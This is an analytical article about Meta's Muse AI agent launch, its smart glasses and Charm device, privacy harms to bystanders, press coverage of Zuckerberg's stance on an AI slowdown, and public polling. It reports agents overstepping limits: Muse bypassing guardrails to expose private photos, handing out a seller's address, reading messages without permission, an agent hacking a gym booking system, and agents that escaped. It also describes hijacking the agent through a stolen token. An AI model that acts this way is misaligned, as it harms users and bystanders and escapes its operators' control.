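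Meta also recruited three founders of Virtue AI, a startup that makes security tools for AI. They agreed in June to join Meta Superintelligence Labs with members of their team, according to Axios' *Meta poaches Virtue AI bigwigs to boost security* (2026). One of them, Dawn Song, signed the July appeal for a framework to slow AI development. The recruits had less than eleven weeks before the launch, so they probably influenced Muse's testing more than its basic design.

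But some of the delay looks like ordinary product development. In May, Reuters, citing The Information, reported that Meta aimed to finish internal testing by the end of June. Muse came out ten weeks after that. While Meta was holding Muse back for safety, it was also still improving the underlying model. On September 2 it released Muse Spark 1.3, which it said was significantly better at coding and agent tasks. Wang expected the improvements to help with personal agents, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse Spark 1.3 as personal agent work continues* (2026).

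Hours before the launch, *Meta wants you to trust its Muse AI with your calendar* (Gangwar, 2026) relayed a report that Muse had just moved from internal testing to a small trial with a waitlist and invitation codes. If that was right, ordinary users had very little time with the agent before everyone in the country could get it. Security researchers are good at finding deliberate attacks but are less likely to notice what goes wrong when a tired parent gives a vague instruction.

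### The private photos

The most damaging claim about the launch is that employees testing Muse saw it expose private photos that same week. The claim comes from Paul's September 8 report, which drew on internal posts.

One post said that the agent, when asked to identify the toys in pictures from a child's birthday party, got around its guardrails and exposed someone's personal iCloud photos. Paul called this a serious security flaw. She wrote that employees had reported mixed results "as recently as this week", but she didn't date this post or specify who could see the photos. Her report therefore supports the claim that at least one employee had described such an exposure by launch day, but not that several people saw it happen or that it happened in launch week.

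Even the narrower claim is bad for Meta, which had spent months trying to prevent this sort of behavior. Although nobody had attacked the agent, it went past its limits to complete a harmless task, much like the agent that hacked a booking system to get its owner into gym classes. Meta may have fixed the flaw before releasing Muse to the public, but it didn't respond when Reuters asked about the incidents in the posts.

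Paul also reported praise. One employee had found Muse so useful for arranging a three-week honeymoon in Indonesia that it became "the third participant". And Shah was surely right that nobody can promise an agent will never make a mistake. But Meta set the standard itself, decided that Muse met it, and would have fallen behind its rivals if it had decided otherwise. Paul also reported that major technical and security incidents inside Meta had risen 40 percent from the previous year, because of a surge in AI-written code and problems with agents, and that staff were spending 70 percent more time dealing with them. Those figures make it harder to trust the company's judgment of its own software.

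### The Mac flaw and other incidents

Meta released a Mac version of Muse on September 17, nine days after the launch. With the user's permission, it could access local files, notes, calendars and messages. Four days later Patrick Wardle, a security researcher who used to work for the National Security Agency, disclosed a serious flaw in it.

Muse lets people dictate requests, and the Mac app sends the recording away for transcription. Wardle found an undocumented setting that controlled where the recording went. Malicious software already on the Mac could change that setting without any special permission, redirect the traffic and capture the user's token. Meta's servers use this token to verify that a request comes from the user, so whoever held it could control the agent. Wardle demonstrated this by using a hijacked session to locate a linked iPhone in Barcelona and start a Bluetooth scan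 on it.

Meta removed the setting within a day, and Wardle confirmed the fix. David Singleton of Meta Superintelligence Labs pointed out that an attacker couldn't exploit the flaw remotely, because it required software already running on the victim's computer. Wardle noted in reply that attackers often trick people into pasting a command that installs such software. Columbus also noted that the flaw didn't defeat Sentinel or the other protections in Meta's cloud.

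This is fairly good evidence for Zuckerberg. A respected outsider embarrassed Meta in public, and the company repaired the damage almost immediately. But the mistake was basic, and it came just after a long delay meant to make Muse secure. Meta evidently didn't take the same care with an app it released a week and a half later as it had with the cloud system.

Other failures involved no attacker. Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Meta's Muse AI surprises users* described two at the end of September. In one, a man asked Muse to sell a keyboard on Facebook Marketplace. Muse agreed to a bad price, gave the buyer the man's home address, and then failed to tell the man that the buyer had come. The buyer, who had driven half an hour, went home angry without the keyboard. In the other, Muse reportedly read a technology columnist's private messages without his explicit permission.

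The seller can stop using Muse, and Meta has good reason to stop it from giving out addresses. But the buyer lost an hour and may never have chosen to use Muse. The people Muse remembers may not have chosen to use it either. In *Meta Muse AI agent raises privacy fears for non-users*, Krištopaitytė (2026) was concerned about friends, relatives and other contacts whose details end up in an agent's memory. Ana can tell Muse to forget her friend's diet or keep it out of Meta's training data, but her friend may not know that Muse has stored it.

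Employers have a similar problem. A worker can connect a company account to Muse, and Columbus found no central way for the company's security staff to see what the agent can reach or what it has done. Meta gives that record to the user, so the company may have trouble finding out if a worker makes a mistake. In a test on a personal account, Muse wrote a row of data into a live Google spreadsheet in nine seconds. Meta didn't reply to Columbus's questions before he published.

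Outsiders have also had much better access to some parts of Muse than to others. Wardle could take apart the Mac app because it ran on a computer he controlled. Sentinel and the virtual machines run in Meta's cloud, where a researcher can attack them from an ordinary account but can't see how often Sentinel approves something it should have blocked. Meta can count those failures and could publish the results. If it doesn't, an outsider would need something like the access Amodei wants for embedded evaluators to measure them.

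## The smart glasses, VR glasses and Muse Charm

Zuckerberg spent much of the hour-long keynote on devices that let people use an AI assistant without taking out a phone. By December 5, Meta was selling new smart glasses and the Muse Charm, but its virtual-reality glasses were still months from release. The table lists the prices and dates Meta gave in September, most of which Huamani and Ortutay reported, and what had happened since.

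| Device | What it senses | What it does | Price | Status on December 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ray-Ban Meta Audio | Sound | Music, calls, AI assistant | From $349 | On sale since October |
| Ray-Ban Meta (third generation) | Sound, photos, video | The same, plus hands-free filming and questions about what the wearer sees | From $449 | On sale since September 23 |
| Meta Ray-Ban Display | Sound, photos, video, wrist signals | Shows directions and video calls in the right lens | $799 at its 2025 launch | On sale, with new software |
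| Hearing enhancement | Sound | Turns supported glasses into a hearing aid | $150, or a Meta One subscription | Promised in the US for late 2026 |
| Meta VR Glasses | Voice, eye and hand movements | Films, games, several apps at once | $1,299 | Due in spring 2027 |
| Muse Charm | Sound, touch, images | Muse on a keychain | $299 | On sale since December 3 |

### What shipped, and what reviewers thought

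Reviewers liked the glasses without a camera best. *Ray-Ban Meta Audio glasses review* (Bell, 2026) called them "a win for everyone" because they look normal, sound good and last much longer on a charge. Tom's Guide's *I've been testing Ray-Ban Meta Audio glasses for 72 hours* called dropping the camera "the absolute right call".

Bell was less impressed with the flagship model, writing in *Ray-Ban Meta (Gen 3) review* (Bell, 2026) that the upgrades were minor and cost too much. The starting price is $70, or 18 percent, higher than the previous generation's 2025 starting price of $379. According to Techsponential's analyst report *Meta Connect 2026* (2026), the new model adds a sixth microphone and about an hour of battery life.

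The Display glasses come with a wristband that lets the wearer control them with small hand movements, as GamesBeat's *Ray-Ban Meta AI glasses Gen 2 will feature in-lens display* described at their launch. Meta announced new features for them, such as cycling directions and a hologram of the user for video calls, but no new hardware. It also began selling them online, after a year of rarely being able to meet demand. Techsponential's analyst mostly keeps his own pair in a drawer because they support only a narrow range of prescriptions.

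The VR glasses are the biggest technical advance. They weigh about 100 grams, a fifth as much as Meta's Quest 3 headset, but they need a connected battery pack. Herrera (2026), in *Meta announces new lightweight virtual reality glasses to one-up Apple's Vision Pro*, compared them with Apple's headset, which costs around $3,700 and has not caught on. Zuckerberg told the audience Meta would now make fewer VR devices and release them only when it had "real breakthroughs".

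Meta had built only a few working Charms when Zuckerberg showed one in September, but it met its December deadline. It opened orders on December 1 and launched the device two days later, according to a MacRumors report quoted in Tsai's *Muse Charm* (2026). Customers have to order it through their Muse agent, according to Bell's *Meta's Muse Charm is on sale now for $299* (2026). To use the Charm, the owner presses a button and speaks. TechSpot's *Meta's Muse Charm is a $299 pocket AI gadget* (2026) describes a touchscreen of about two inches that mainly displays Muse's mascot, and GadgetBond's *Meta launches Muse Charm, a $299 pocket AI companion* (2026) lists two cameras. Meta promises up to 24 hours of battery life and includes a year of 5G service. The Charm can take notes during a meeting or offer to rebook a flight when the price falls.

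After two days on sale, nobody had used the Charm long enough to know whether it was worth carrying. The closest precedent is the Ai Pin, a clip-on AI device that the startup Humane sold for $699 in 2024 and discontinued less than a year later. The Charm has a better chance of succeeding because it costs less than half as much and runs an agent that people already use.

### Why an agent might not need a phone

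Zuckerberg has long predicted that wearable AI will replace the smartphone as people's main way of using technology. AI agents strengthen his case because they can do much of the tapping and scrolling themselves, and they are more useful if they can see what their owners are doing. If Ana's boiler shows an error code, for example, she can look at it through her glasses and ask about it, instead of unlocking her phone, opening an app, taking a picture and typing a question. Zuckerberg said that for anyone not wearing glasses, the Charm would be "by far the fastest way to talk to your Muse" and to show it their surroundings.

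Alex Himel, who runs Meta's wearables business, told Fried that AI is "what's going to enable the next big platform" (*Meta debuts "Muse Charm," bringing viral assistant to keychain*, 2026). Meta has a commercial reason to want a new platform, because Apple and Google control the phones on which people use its apps. Techsponential's analyst sees both the metaverse and the glasses as attempts to build a platform that Meta controls.

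So far, though, Muse has succeeded on phones, reaching first place in Apple's American App Store. Zuckerberg expects the glasses to replace the phone, but they do not yet have Muse, his own demonstration product. Meta said in September only that it would come to the glasses "in the coming months". Until then, wearers have Meta AI, the company's more limited assistant.

A phone also has a good screen, which matters more for an agent than he suggests. Muse depends on its owner to check purchases before approving them. Ana can check a 40-item grocery order on her phone in a minute. She would find this tedious on a two-inch screen and almost impossible if a voice read her the list.

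Parekh thinks Muse matters more than the new hardware, most of which he still considers "science projects" for early adopters. Techsponential's analyst mostly uses his own Meta camera glasses to listen to podcasts. Neither account rules out Zuckerberg's forecast, since early smartphones also appealed mainly to enthusiasts.

The devices are also a literal way to put AI in everyone's hands, as Zuckerberg says it should be. Meta promised more than 100 styles of glasses by the end of the year and sales in more countries, including Turkey and the Philippines. Meta's own-brand glasses, which have cameras, start at $299, the same price as the Charm. That is cheap compared with a new iPhone but still a lot of money for most people in the world, and the Charm's free cellular service ends after a year. Meta spreads AI much more widely by giving the Muse app free to anyone with a phone.

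The hearing feature is a better example of hardware that empowers people. American regulators have cleared it as an over-the-counter aid for adults who think they have mild to moderate hearing loss. Traditional hearing aids often cost thousands of dollars, and some people are too embarrassed to wear them. Ordinary-looking glasses with a $150 upgrade could help many of these people. But the feature has little to do with superintelligence, and people who fear AI doom have no reason to object to it.

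### People who never agreed to be filmed

Wearers can film people without their knowledge, and Meta may receive some of the images and sound the glasses capture. Both problems have already caused harm.

Toluwa Omitowoju didn't know that a man wearing Meta glasses had secretly filmed her until friends and old acquaintances sent her the video, according to CBS News' *Woman covertly filmed by Meta AI smart glasses* (2026). She estimated that it had received more than 200,000 views. In *Senators Demand Meta Answer for 'Pervert Glasses' Following 404 Media Investigation*, Cole (2026) described men who wore the glasses into massage parlors across the United States, asked the workers for sex, and posted the videos on Instagram accounts with hundreds of thousands of followers. Another woman told the BBC that strangers bombarded her with calls because her phone number appeared with a video of her,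 and that men who had seen it stalked her at work.

These cases don't show how common the abuse is. People could film strangers secretly long before Meta sold glasses, but glasses remove most of the warning that a phone gives. Someone filming with a phone usually has to hold it up, so others have a chance to object or leave.

Owners have also complained about being recorded. More than 70 people brought the lawsuit over intimate footage that reached contractors in Kenya. Meta dropped the contractors less than two months after Swedish journalists reported on their work in March. *Senators Launch Inquiry Into Meta's 'Pervert Glasses'* (Yildirim, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs said they often hadn't known their glasses had captured those moments. In October, other owners complained that their glasses had begun recording conversations without their consent after an update. Meta said it had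 fixed the problem but did not explain the cause.

Future glasses could collect much more. The *New York Times* reported in February that Meta planned to add facial recognition, perhaps this year, which would let wearers identify strangers and get information about them (EPIC's *Senators Demand Answers on Meta's Plans for Facial Recognition 'Smart' Glasses* (2026)). *Urge transparency from Meta on its plan to integrate technology* (2026), from Senator Markey's office, acknowledged that this might help blind people. Meta has also tested a "super-sensing" prototype that takes a photo every few seconds and samples sound all day, according to a *Financial Times* report relayed by The News International's *Meta is testing AI smart glasses that remember your day* (2026). Meta says it wouldn't store the raw footage, but information extracted from it could still help train AI.

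In late October, Senators Ron Wyden and Edward Markey accused Meta of selling a product "tailor-made for invading the privacy of its users and bystanders". They wrote that the company had identified the risk to bystanders before it launched its glasses in 2021. They also asked whether people can have Meta delete data that someone else's glasses collected about them. Mangalam (2026) reported in *Senators send stern letter to Meta over privacy risks* that the senators gave the company until November 25 to answer.

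Techsponential's analyst wrote that sales of Ray-Ban Meta glasses have increased despite the backlash. Covert filming mostly hurts people who aren't customers, so the commercial incentive Zuckerberg relies on does little to prevent it.

The glasses are also a small test of Zuckerberg's belief that spreading a technology widely makes it safer. Giving everyone the same technology protects people only when they can use it to prevent or undo the harm. If everyone wore the glasses, Omitowoju could have filmed the man who was filming her, but this would not have taken his video of her off the internet.

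### Meta's answers for bystanders

Meta has mostly tried to stop the wearers who behave worst. In July, Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, said the platform would ban users who post videos of themselves harassing or pranking people with the glasses. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Meta added a privacy-safety feature to its AI glasses* that Meta also announced an update against covert recording that month. By August, the company said the glasses would no longer record if the wearer covered the light that warns bystanders.

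This closes an easy loophole, but people have been modifying the glasses for years to disable the light. The light also only helps if bystanders notice it and know what it means. The third-generation model has the same privacy controls as before, according to Tom's Guide's *Ray-Ban Meta (gen 3) smart glasses*.

Google says its smart glasses will also have face redaction, which hides people's faces in images (Izadi, 2026, in *Designing for privacy on intelligent eyewear*). Meta could do the same whenever a wearer asks the AI about something other than a person, since the AI doesn't need to see a nearby diner's face to translate a menu, for example.

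The title of TechRadar's *Perv glasses no more?* refers to the reputation Meta hoped its audio glasses would improve. Techsponential's analyst doubts that privacy complaints led Meta to make the glasses, because the company started working on them well before the backlash and seems to have wanted a lighter, cheaper product.

The audio model has no camera, so people near a wearer don't have to worry about being filmed by it, but it still has microphones. Anyone who wants to film strangers can still buy a model with a camera, and Meta's own-brand camera glasses cost $50 less than the audio model. Two months after the audio glasses went on sale, Meta began selling the Charm, which puts two cameras on a keychain.

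### How Private Processing works

Meta's Private Processing is meant to address the fear that the company itself will see what its users do. WhatsApp already uses a version for AI features that read messages. At Connect, Meta said it was preparing one for the glasses, which are too small to do all the processing themselves. Pogorelec (2026) explains the design in *Meta locks itself out of user data on its AI glasses*.

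Suppose Ana asks her glasses what a plumber told her last week.

1. The glasses use an anonymous token to show that the request is legitimate without revealing which account it came from. They collect tokens at random times, so the timing doesn't identify her either.
2. A relay run by another company forwards the encrypted request to a gateway, which chooses a secure machine in the cloud.
3. The glasses check that machine's hardware and software against a public ledger that nobody can quietly edit. If the check fails, they don't send her data.
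4. The machine works on the request in a trusted execution environment. PPC Land describes this as an isolated region of a processor, where unauthorized people can't read the data or change the code.
5. Meta stores Ana's past conversations in encrypted form, but she has the key. Her device sends it to the secure machine, which finds the plumber's advice and answers her.

This is much better than a promise not to look. Meta would have to break its own system to read Ana's data, and outsiders could check the ledger for suspicious changes to the software. If the design works as described, contractors could not label any data that stays inside the system.

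The system still has weaknesses. The machine has to read Ana's data to answer her, and a security expert quoted by CyberInsider said of the WhatsApp version that no AI system processing private messages is "zero-risk". The ledger can expose a bad change only if somebody competent is watching. The system protects only data sent to it for processing, so it can't stop the glasses from recording when they shouldn't or Ana from posting a video.

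Private Processing does even less for the plumber, since it protects against Meta and not against Ana. His words are in her history, though he may never have agreed to this, and he has no key to read or delete them. Private Processing could also lead to more recording, because people may be happier to wear glasses that keep a record of everything if they know Meta can't see it. Meta designed the system partly for continuous transcription and long-term recall.

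### Why privacy doesn't settle the argument about AI doom

Privacy was the one risk Zuckerberg addressed in the keynote, but it is a different problem from the one that worries Amodei and Coxon. A swarm of misaligned agents would be just as dangerous if Meta removed the cameras from its glasses, since it would run in data centers. Slowing down frontier models would not have helped the massage parlor workers, because the men who harassed them needed only a hidden camera and an Instagram account.

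Better privacy can make dangerous AI harder to detect. Pogorelec notes that Private Processing limits how Meta's engineers can diagnose failures, because they can't inspect the secure machine's memory. If Meta protected a powerful agent this way, its staff would also have trouble noticing if a user was planning an attack with it or if the agent was pursuing its own goal. Meta could run automatic monitors inside the secure machine that report only serious warning signs. Users would then have to trust Meta's definition of a serious warning sign, and Meta would have to rely on the monitors to catch dangers its staff couldn't see.

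## How the press reported the stance, and what the public thinks of AI's pace

Some journalists who covered Connect led with Zuckerberg's optimism, and others wrote mostly about glasses or the Muse Charm. Newton (2026), in *Can Muse make us forget the metaverse?*, thought Zuckerberg was also trying to reassure investors. The news reports that mentioned any disagreement presented the future of AI as a matter for executives, and none of the news reports cited public opinion. Polls from the same autumn suggest that most Americans think AI is developing too fast.

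### Nine accounts of the keynote and the interview

Seven of these accounts are about the keynote. Reuters wrote about the NBC interview, and Stern's newsletter covered both.

| Account | Subject of the headline | Remarks on AI's future | How the account treats them | Critic or poll |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huamani and Ortutay, Associated Press | Wearables and Muse, then the pushback against "AI doom" | Yes, near the top | Optimism, in contrast to rivals' calls for a slowdown | Neither |
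| Pérez, with EFE | Empowering people, against calls to regulate AI | Yes, at the top | A defense of spreading AI widely | Neither, though Altman and Amodei appear as background |
| Fried, Axios | Muse Charm | Only his forecast for Muse | A product prediction | Neither |
| Herrera, Fortune | VR glasses against Apple's headset | Only the promise of personal superintelligence | A closing sales pitch | Neither |
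| Newton, Platformer | Whether Muse can make people forget the metaverse | His forecast for Muse | A story for investors | Newton himself |
| Siegler, Spyglass | Meta's comeback | Briefly | A dig at "the Doomers" | Siegler, on distrust of Meta |
| Heer, Pixel Envy | A magazine profile of Zuckerberg | No | Heer wrote about hardware, privacy and advertising | Heer himself |
| Reuters | Opposition to an industrywide slowdown | Yes, from the interview | An argument about coordination | Neither, though Coxon appears as background |
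| Stern, The New Things | Her interview | Yes, from the interview | A claim that AI companies can police themselves | Stern's own questions |

None of the five news reports, from the Associated Press, EFE, Axios, Fortune and Reuters, quoted anyone answering Zuckerberg. The Associated Press had done better in August, when Ortutay and another colleague asked Anthony Aguirre and Matt Lane about his essay. A lack of time may partly explain the difference. Stern published her newsletter at about 8:20 p.m. Eastern, moments after the keynote ended, and Huamani and Ortutay's story is timestamped 9:47 p.m., so they had less than an hour and a half to cover half a dozen products and Zuckerberg's remarks on the future of humanity.

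The same ideas had already drawn criticism in August, when *TechCrunch* journalists discussed the essay on a podcast, summarized in *Why people aren't buying Mark Zuckerberg's AI future* (2026). Rebecca Bellan thought Zuckerberg was positioning himself "almost like an anti-Dario". She objected that he had once promised people a way to talk to their friends, and that they got ragebait and advertisements instead. Her colleague Russell Brandom had written that the essay was "exactly why people don't like AI."

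Some outlets that left the dispute out of their product reports covered it separately. A week before Fortune compared the VR glasses with Apple's, it ran a piece by Quiroz-Gutierrez that placed Zuckerberg's position closer to Jensen Huang's than to Amodei's. On September 22, Newton (2026) asked in *Muse is having a moment* whether consumer agents are the future or a mirage. He had already written a column about existential risk, which he called "once a fringe obsession of Bay Area rationalists" and now suddenly everyone's topic. But someone who read only about the new glasses would have read that superintelligence was coming, and nothing about why many people in the industry fear it.

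### Where the word "doom" came from

The "AI doom" headline comes from an Associated Press story by Huamani and Ortutay, which AsiaOne, a Singapore news site, republished with the same wording. The *Atlanta Journal-Constitution*'s *Zuckerberg pushes back against AI doom* (2026), published on September 25, put the dispute first in its headline and mentioned the wearables and the agent only in the second half.

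The word "doom" doesn't appear in any of the remarks these reporters quoted from the stage. Zuckerberg may have said it during the hour, but reporters with "AI doom" in their headline would have had good reason to quote it. He did use the word in an interview with Stern, when he complained about rhetoric "filled with doom". She published the interview before the Associated Press story came out, so it might have influenced the headline, although the story doesn't mention it. More likely, "AI doom" was an editor's short name for what Zuckerberg was arguing against.

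Journalists had been using the word "doom" in their coverage of Zuckerberg since the summer. ANI's *Mark Zuckerberg Slams AI Rivals Over Controlled Development* (2026) summarized his July interview with the *New York Times* as a complaint about "doom-filled discourse", and Knapp's headline included the phrase "More Openness, Less Doom". In the August essay, Zuckerberg described the worst case less dismissively, as AI putting humanity "in peril".

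Readers who see that Zuckerberg is pushing back against "doom" may picture an optimist cheering up pessimists. They would be more likely to ask whether the warnings are right if the headline used "warnings of catastrophe" instead.

### What each framing changes

"AI doom" also combines fear of AI with support for a slowdown, though people can hold one view without the other. Nick Rowley, the lawyer suing to stop the slowdown, shares Coxon's fear of extinction but rejects Amodei's remedy. Someone as optimistic as Zuckerberg could still support a coordinated slowdown as insurance. Zuckerberg's opposition to the slowdown is therefore weaker evidence of how he views the danger than the headline implies.

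In the body of their Associated Press story, Huamani and Ortutay described a disagreement about who should control the pace of AI. The headline was less precise, presenting it as a disagreement about whether the future will be good.

Pérez described a third dispute, about regulation, mentioning that Altman had asked the UN Security Council for more international cooperation on AI days earlier and that Trump had rejected global regulation at the UN that same week. The comparison makes Zuckerberg look more firmly allied with Trump against government control than he seems to be. He had reportedly helped persuade the Trump administration to drop a plan for a standards body, but the remarks Pérez quoted were about spreading AI widely rather than about regulation. In August he had also proposed giving officials early access to models still in training, which few committed opponents of government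 involvement would suggest.

Reuters came closest to the actual disagreement with Amodei by focusing on whether companies should coordinate. It quoted no critic, but it ended its report with Meta's $18 billion settlement over harm to young users, which gave readers a reason to doubt that companies police themselves. Huamani and Ortutay didn't mention the settlement.

Summaries can also change what Zuckerberg was rejecting. NBC News headlined the interview as a rejection of an industrywide slowdown. ClawBeat's *Mark Zuckerberg rejects calls for industrywide AI slowdown* (2026) kept that headline but said the other side wanted "a temporary halt or significant regulation". Amodei had said he was not asking anyone to halt training. Many people who would find a halt absurd might accept a few extra months of testing, so describing the proposal as a halt makes Zuckerberg's position look easier to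 defend than it is.

The product reports had a different weakness. They tended to make "superintelligence" sound like a product feature. Fried and Herrera both quoted Zuckerberg's promises of personal superintelligence without asking whether anyone could control it. Fried's photograph shows him in front of a slide with the title of his essay, "The future is for everyone", but she didn't explain the essay's argument. Their focus on products was reasonable, since most of the keynote was about them and readers who want to know what a pair of glasses costs don't need an explanation of the alignment problem.

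Newton had another explanation for the optimism. He suspected that Meta was promoting Muse so heavily partly to convey momentum to investors in a year of enormous capital spending. He pointed out that Muse was getting its own hardware, a keychain, even though it had a tiny fraction of the 100 million users that Meta's Threads app had reached in five days. Threads had reached that number without any hardware of its own. Newton had seen a similar push in 2016, at a Facebook developer conference devoted mainly to bots for shopping and reading news by message. By 2018 Facebook was winding the platform down.

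Newton's comparison is a good reason to doubt the sales forecast, but it has little bearing on safety. Coxon could still be right about frontier models even if Muse fails as the bots did and Zuckerberg turns out to be wrong about consumers. The comparison is also limited because the 2016 bots were rudimentary, and Muse can already do much of what they were supposed to do but couldn't.

Newton and Siegler disagreed about the keynote but noticed the same omission. Newton wrote that Zuckerberg barely mentioned the company's core products, and Siegler struggled to recall any reference to Facebook. Siegler admired the speech but wrote that those products had hurt many people, perhaps millions. Meta's products are the best available evidence of what the company does when something popular turns out to be harmful, and leaving them out made it easier for Zuckerberg to sound optimistic.

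### What Americans think

Zuckerberg told the audience that people "in the industry" have a wide range of views about the future, but the general public leans strongly toward the view that AI is developing too fast. In *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (AP-NORC, 2026), published on October 8, 64 percent of American adults said so, 8 percent said it is developing too slowly, and 28 percent gave neither answer. The Associated Press, which had published its keynote story two weeks earlier, runs AP-NORC in partnership with NORC, a research organization at the University of Chicago.

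Sampling error can't explain a gap that large. In a random sample of 1,000 people, a result of 64 percent has a margin of error of about 3 points, or roughly 4 after pollsters weight the answers to match the population. With either margin, the true figure would still be a clear majority.

An AP-NORC poll found that majorities of both parties think AI is moving "too fast", less than a month after President Trump called AI taking over the world a hoax. Republicans who gave that answer didn't necessarily disagree with him. They might worry about AI's pace because of layoffs or its effect on homework, and still agree that talk of human extinction is nonsense.

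Quinnipiac University asked about extinction more directly in September, and 73 percent of Americans said they were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, according to Our World in Data's *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (2026). That is a remarkable number for an idea that was obscure a few years ago, but it doesn't mean that 73 percent expect a catastrophe. Someone who puts the chance at 1 percent could reasonably be very concerned, because the loss would be so great. The "somewhat concerned" group also includes people who rarely think about the subject but would feel odd telling a pollster they aren't concerned about a threat to human survival.

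Our World in Data compared five surveys to address the problem of wording, and found more Americans negative than positive about AI in every one. A badly worded question is unlikely to explain the same result in all five. The comparison is weaker evidence about fear of catastrophe, because a teacher tired of machine-written essays and a researcher afraid of a botnet would both count as negative, though only the researcher has a reason to want Amodei's checkpoints.

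*Global Attitudes on AI 2026*, an Ipsos survey of 32 countries, found people in Asia and Latin America more excited about AI, and people in Europe and North America more nervous. Ipsos has long warned that online respondents in some of the poorer countries it surveys are more urban, educated and connected than the population as a whole, so the survey may overstate excitement there. The regional difference still matters to both sides, because Meta chose to launch Muse in one of the more nervous countries, and Amodei would eventually need cooperation from governments whose citizens are more enthusiastic about AI than Americans are.

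### Whether concern has grown

The Pew Research Center has asked Americans several times whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. The share who were more concerned was 37 percent in 2021 and 38 percent in December 2022, a few weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT. It rose to 52 percent by August 2023. Pew surveyed about 11,000 people each time, far too many for a 14-point rise to be chance. The share then barely changed, at 51 percent in 2024 and 50 percent in 2025.

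Earlier Ipsos surveys showed a similar trend. The share of people who agreed that AI products and services make them nervous rose from 39 percent in late 2021 to 52 percent in 2023, and was 50 percent in 2024. The countries surveyed changed a little between those years, so small differences aren't meaningful, but the 13-point rise probably reflects a real change. People could also agree that AI products excite them, and slightly more than half did in 2024. Many were evidently both nervous and excited, which a poll that made them choose between hope and fear would not show.

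Polling by Gallup and Bentley University moved the other way. It asked Americans whether AI does more harm than good, more good than harm, or equal amounts of each. The share who chose more harm fell from 40 percent in 2023 to 31 percent in 2024, and stayed there in 2025. This is compatible with Pew's figures, since someone can become more aware of AI's benefits and still worry about where it is going.

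So concern rose sharply around the time ChatGPT made AI familiar, then leveled off for about two years. All of these measurements were taken before OpenAI's agents escaped and Coxon resigned, so they can't show how Americans reacted to either event.

In April 2023, the polling company YouGov found 46 percent of Americans very or somewhat concerned that AI would cause the end of the human race. That is 27 points below Quinnipiac's 73 percent, but the two polls aren't directly comparable. Quinnipiac's phrase, "threaten human survival", is milder than YouGov's. Also, 13 percent of YouGov's respondents said they weren't sure, and different pollsters reach people in different ways. Some of the gap may well be a real change, but nobody can tell how much until one of the two pollsters repeats its own question.

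### What these polls leave open

The 64 percent who think AI is moving too fast don't necessarily support Amodei's plan. They gave an opinion about pace without being told the downsides of slowing down. Zuckerberg would probably say that slowing down might delay new medicines and help China catch up. Amodei would say that a short delay could prevent an enormous disaster. A pollster could test both arguments by giving each to a randomly chosen part of the sample and then asking everyone the same question. If support for slowing down fell sharply among people who heard the downsides, the 64 percent figure would be much less useful to Amodei.

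The polls also don't show why people are worried. Pew recorded its big rise in worry three years before Coxon resigned, so September's doom-filled rhetoric, which Zuckerberg might blame, can't explain that rise. In August, Amodei argued that the backlash against AI was fundamentally a crisis of trust, according to the article about the *TechCrunch* podcast. If he is right, a more cheerful keynote from a company that many people distrust is unlikely to help much.

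Public opinion matters to Zuckerberg's argument because he bases his optimism on faith in people, and a majority of Americans would apparently prefer AI to develop more slowly. Their opinions aren't evidence about whether AI is dangerous, since most of the people Quinnipiac interviewed have never studied a misaligned model.

Zuckerberg could reply that people show what they want by what they use. This is partly right, since giving up a helpful product is harder than complaining to a pollster. But people can sensibly use something and also wish that everyone used less of it. A student might use AI because her classmates do, and still prefer a school where nobody did. She is in the same position as the two labs that each race because the other might. Her use of AI shows what she wants given what everyone else is doing, while a poll question about the pace of AI lets her say how she wants everyone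 to behave.

The headline figures don't show whether people who worry about AI's pace avoid AI products. If 64 of every 100 adults think AI is developing too fast and 50 of the 100 use it every week, anywhere from 14 to 50 of them could be both worried and weekly users. That is between 22 and 78 percent of the worried group.

Muse's early success also doesn't settle whether Meta can win over people who don't already want AI to move faster. The United States has roughly 265 million adults, so the 8 percent who think AI is developing too slowly amount to about 21 million people, more than eight times the 2.5 million downloads Muse had just before the keynote. Every early user could have come from that minority.

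Zuckerberg's argument about commercial incentives depends on whether people who worry about AI refuse to use agents. If they refuse, Meta stands to lose most of its potential American customers and has a strong reason to reassure them. If they use agents anyway, because agents are convenient or their employers expect it, companies can keep growing without earning their trust. Researchers could find out by asking the same people about their fears every few months and recording which agents they install, what access they grant, and whether they stop using them after something goes wrong.

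## What Zuckerberg and Meta did after the keynote

On October 12, less than three weeks after the keynote, Meta released its most capable models so far, Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full. Zuckerberg told the *Financial Times* that they had brought Meta to the frontier, and he again rejected a coordinated slowdown, according to *Meta’s Muse models reach the AI frontier* (Forlini, 2026). At the time of the keynote, Meta's models had trailed those of the leading companies. If Zuckerberg was right about the new models, a slowdown among the leading companies would now have to include Meta.

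### What the new models can do

Both models accept text, images, video and audio, and reply in text. Meta built them largely for agents, and emphasizes memory and persistence in its launch post. A feature Meta calls Active Memory lets a model keep useful facts between conversations and retrieve them when they matter. Active Focus lets it continue a long task after something goes wrong. For example, if an insurer's website rejects Ana's claim form, the agent might work out which document is missing and resubmit the form.

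Persistence helps an agent get through a badly designed form, but it is dangerous when the obstacle is there for a reason. The agent that hacked a gym's booking system and the early version of Muse that exposed private photos both showed this dangerous kind of persistence. Meta says the new models check with users before important actions, and it recommends that a person confirm anything irreversible. This works only if the model can tell which actions are important.

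Meta's own tests put the models ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 in areas including coding and memory. Independent testers were nearly as positive. Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models, combines nine evaluations into an Intelligence Index. *Meta Muse Wonder Full Ties Claude Sonnet 5.5 on AI* (Chen, 2026) reports that Muse Wonder Full scored 56 on the index, level with Claude Sonnet 5.5, ahead of GPT-6 Astra at 53 and behind only Claude Opus 5.5 at 58. Another testing firm, Vals, ranked Muse Wonder first on cybersecurity tasks and near the top on several other benchmarks.

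Meta had caught up quickly. Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark 1.1* (2026) shows that Meta's best model scored 51 on the index in July, behind at least four others. The July and October scores aren't on the same scale, since OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol got 59 in July and the newer GPT-6 Astra got less in October. But Meta still rose from fifth place or lower to joint second, so Zuckerberg's claim to have reached the frontier seems fair.

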